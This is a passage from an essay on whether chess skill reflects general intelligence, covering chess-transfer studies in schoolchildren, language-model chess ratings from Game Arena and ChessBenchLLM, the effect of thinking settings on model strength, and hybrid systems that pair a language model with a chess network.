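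Chess may rely substantially on general ability even though skill and ability correlate only weakly among players. Everyone in the samples had enough ability to learn the game, and a correlation reflects only the differences between them. Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess players as a group score about half a standard deviation higher than people who don't play. They think the likeliest reason is that abler people take up chess and do well at it.

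The evidence that chess makes people more intelligent gets weaker as the experiments get better. Children who had chess lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than other children on tests of thinking and schoolwork. But most of the studies compared them with children who did nothing extra, so excitement at a new activity could explain the gain. In the only study that gave the comparison group another activity, the advantage was 0.10 standard deviations.

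Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger randomised trial, with more than 4,000 children in England. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, 100 schools took part, and children in the chess group had 30 hours of lessons from an experienced player, usually in place of subjects such as music or PE. A year after the lessons ended, Jerrim and colleagues found no effect on mathematics, reading or science scores. Children are still beginners after 30 hours of lessons, so the trial didn't directly test what decades of chess might do. But Sala and Gobet argue that expert skill should transfer even less, because much of it consists of chunks that occur only on a chessboard.

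A master's chess knowledge is about as narrow as a chess engine's, but the master also has other human abilities, including the one used to learn chess.

### Language models at the chessboard

Language models come closer to that combination than any earlier program. Their developers trained them on text to answer questions, write programs and do many other things, and the models learned some chess in the process. In August 2025 Google and its data-science platform Kaggle launched Game Arena, where these models play one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* presented games as a test of general problem-solving but conceded that Stockfish and AlphaZero "would beat every frontier model without a doubt".

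OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess tournament, in which eight models played without engines or other tools. The organisers also had every pair of models play more than 40 games off camera. From these games they estimated ratings on a human scale of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for the runner-up, Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. An average club player would have had a fair chance against either.

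*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and a later round with models available in February 2026. At each turn a model receives the position and the moves so far in standard chess notation, and replies with one move. It gets no list of legal moves. If its move is illegal, it has three more attempts, with no hint of what was wrong, and after a fourth failure it loses the game. Each pair played 40 games, 20 with each colour. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1325 (95 percent range 1217 to 1428), and o3 was third with 1009. These ratings can't be compared with human ones, because the scale sets the weakest model at zero. Based on the gap in their ratings, Gemini 3 Pro should score about 86 points in 100 games against o3.

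The best models hardly ever tried an illegal move, while the weakest often needed more than ten retries in a game. Most of the errors came after the opening, which the models had probably memorised, and a typical error was leaving the king in check. The models always aimed for the Sicilian Defence when they could choose the opening, so the researchers ran a second version in which games began from 20 different openings, and the ranking barely changed.

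In July 2026 Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ChessArena*, published a harsher verdict. Across more than 800 games, none of their 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateurs rated about 1100, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Newer models have overtaken this result. ChessBenchLLM, a public list, estimates ratings on the scale of the website Lichess from games against engines of known strength. In mid-November 2026 it included these models:

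| Model and thinking setting | Released | Rating | 95 percent range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | February 2026 | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
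| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
| GPT-5, medium | August 2025 | 1085 | 688–1482 | 22 |

Maia-1100 is rated 1628 on this list. Even at the bottom of its rating range, Gemini 4 Carbon should score more than 90 points in 100 games against it. The top rating is based on only 13 games, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Lichess ratings also run higher than FIDE ratings. The list's conversion to FIDE puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2130, a strong amateur, and GPT-6 Astra at about 1760, a good club player. Stockfish would beat both essentially every time.

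Ratings from different tests don't belong on one scale. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating, using three different systems whose results cannot fairly be compared with one another or with Lichess ratings. For example, Kaggle's estimate for o3 is about 350 points above ChessBenchLLM's. Within the single list, Gemini 4 Carbon is about 900 points ahead of o3, which is 19 months older.

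### Intuition or calculation

Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, contrasted language models that play chess with Stockfish, which evaluates millions of positions per second. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, published in February, Kelly wrote that the models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" to cut down the search, "an approach that mirrors human play".

Kelly is right that the models don't use brute force. Before answering, a current model writes out intermediate text, which developers call thinking. If it wrote 10,000 words before a move, it could mention a few thousand positions at most, and Stockfish searches more than that in a thousandth of a second. The number of positions the models consider is much closer to that of de Groot's grandmasters than to an engine's.

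The evidence supports the claim about intuition much less well. A player who relies on recognition should lose little strength when hurried, and Kasparov lost little in his matches against whole teams. Users can set how much thinking a model does, and the two models Kelly praised get much weaker when they think less. On ChessBenchLLM, Gemini 3 Flash falls from a rating of 1866 on the medium setting to 649 on low and 328 on minimal, and Gemini 3 Pro falls from 1963 on high to 623 on medium. A program that plays random legal moves is rated 400 on the same list. Each model rating is based on at least 20 games, and the drops are far larger than the margins of error.

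So almost all of these two models' strength came from the text they wrote before moving, not from what they recognised at a glance. That text isn't necessarily calculation of the kind an engine does, since a model that receives the position as a string of letters may spend much of its thinking working out where the pieces are. More thinking doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 stayed between 378 and 523 on all four settings from low to extra high.

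Kelly's evidence was that the models' thoughts mention mobility, pawn structure and king safety. But Stockfish's hand-written formula scored the same things, so mentioning them doesn't show whether a model is using intuition or calculation. A model trained on chess books will use these terms however it picks its moves. The technical report on Game Arena, which Kelly co-wrote, names "planning, search" as the main mental demand of chess.

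Of the models on the list, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, best fits Kelly's description. It has a rating of 1643 after 118 games, and it plays each move without writing any thinking text, much as a strong player moves immediately in blitz. Its skill probably comes from the records of chess games in its training text. But it may also look ahead internally, as Leela's network does, so even for this model "pattern recognition" is a guess about what happens inside.

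### General systems that play worse

The most general AI systems play chess at an amateur level, while the strongest chess program can do nothing else. This should surprise anyone who thought chess skill was a strong sign of general intelligence. Deep Blue had already shown that great chess skill doesn't require broad abilities, and language models show that a system can do many things and still not be great at chess. GPT-5 can do far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, but its chess rating is more than 500 points lower.

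This is not evidence that language models lack intelligence. A brilliant person who has hardly played chess also loses to a dull one who has played all his life, and the correlation of 0.24 allows for many such cases. On Chollet's definition, the useful question is how quickly a model would improve with practice. But a released model normally keeps the same parameters from one game to the next, so the gains between versions come from training by its developers, who don't publish how much chess that training contains. When Liu and colleagues gave extra chess training to a small model, Qwen3-8B, it came close to much larger reasoning models at chess, but this doesn't show that it had become nearly as intelligent as they were.

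Results from Game Arena's other games suggest that even skill at games is not a single ability in these systems. Gemini 3 Pro led at chess and at Werewolf, a game of bluff and persuasion, but lost money at poker. GPT-5.2 won the poker contest by a clear margin but came fourth at chess. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is the main evidence for a general factor of intelligence. About ten models and three games are too few to test for such a factor in machines, but the results give it little support.

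### A general system with an engine

A language model could play far better chess by sending each position to Stockfish and repeating the answer. It would then be like Jones in Block's example, who relays moves between two grandmasters. A defender could use the systems reply and say that the model and the engine together have the skill. The pair wins games, but the language model adds nothing to the moves, and if someone asked it why a move was good, it would have to make up a reason that played no part in choosing it.

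In October 2026 Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton presented Queen, a system that joins a network from Leela to a small language model. The network processes the board position, and the language model is trained to turn the network's activity into a move and an explanation. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), Queen played 32 games against eight engines and reached 2697 on a rating scale tied to Lichess, more than 450 points above the Gemini model that was tested the same way. With so few games, each rating is uncertain by about 120 points either way, much less than the gap. Queen began at 1782 and reached its final rating over seven rounds of training.

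*Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (Novaknown, 2026) pointed out that Leela's network alone rates 2987, while the language model without it lost all 32 games and rates 514. The chess judgement is plainly in the network. That doesn't settle whether Queen as a whole has the skill, because a master who lost the memory of tens of thousands of patterns would also play like a beginner. Queen differs from Jones in that its language model had to learn to use what the network detects, and its explanations draw on the same source as its moves. This lowers its playing strength by about 290 points, which its developers attribute to the difficulty of expressing expert knowledge in words.

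General systems can also build narrow players. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested chess engines that AI coding agents had written in many programming languages. The best engine, written in Java, rated about 2096 against opponents of known strength, and one of the weakest rated about 520. Engines from two sessions in the same language could differ by nearly 600 points. In Chollet's terms, any intelligence here belongs to the agent, and the engine is only its product. But chess programming is one of the best-documented subjects in computing, so the agents may have been repeating what they had read. A fairer test would be to ask them for a program that plays a game nobody has written about.
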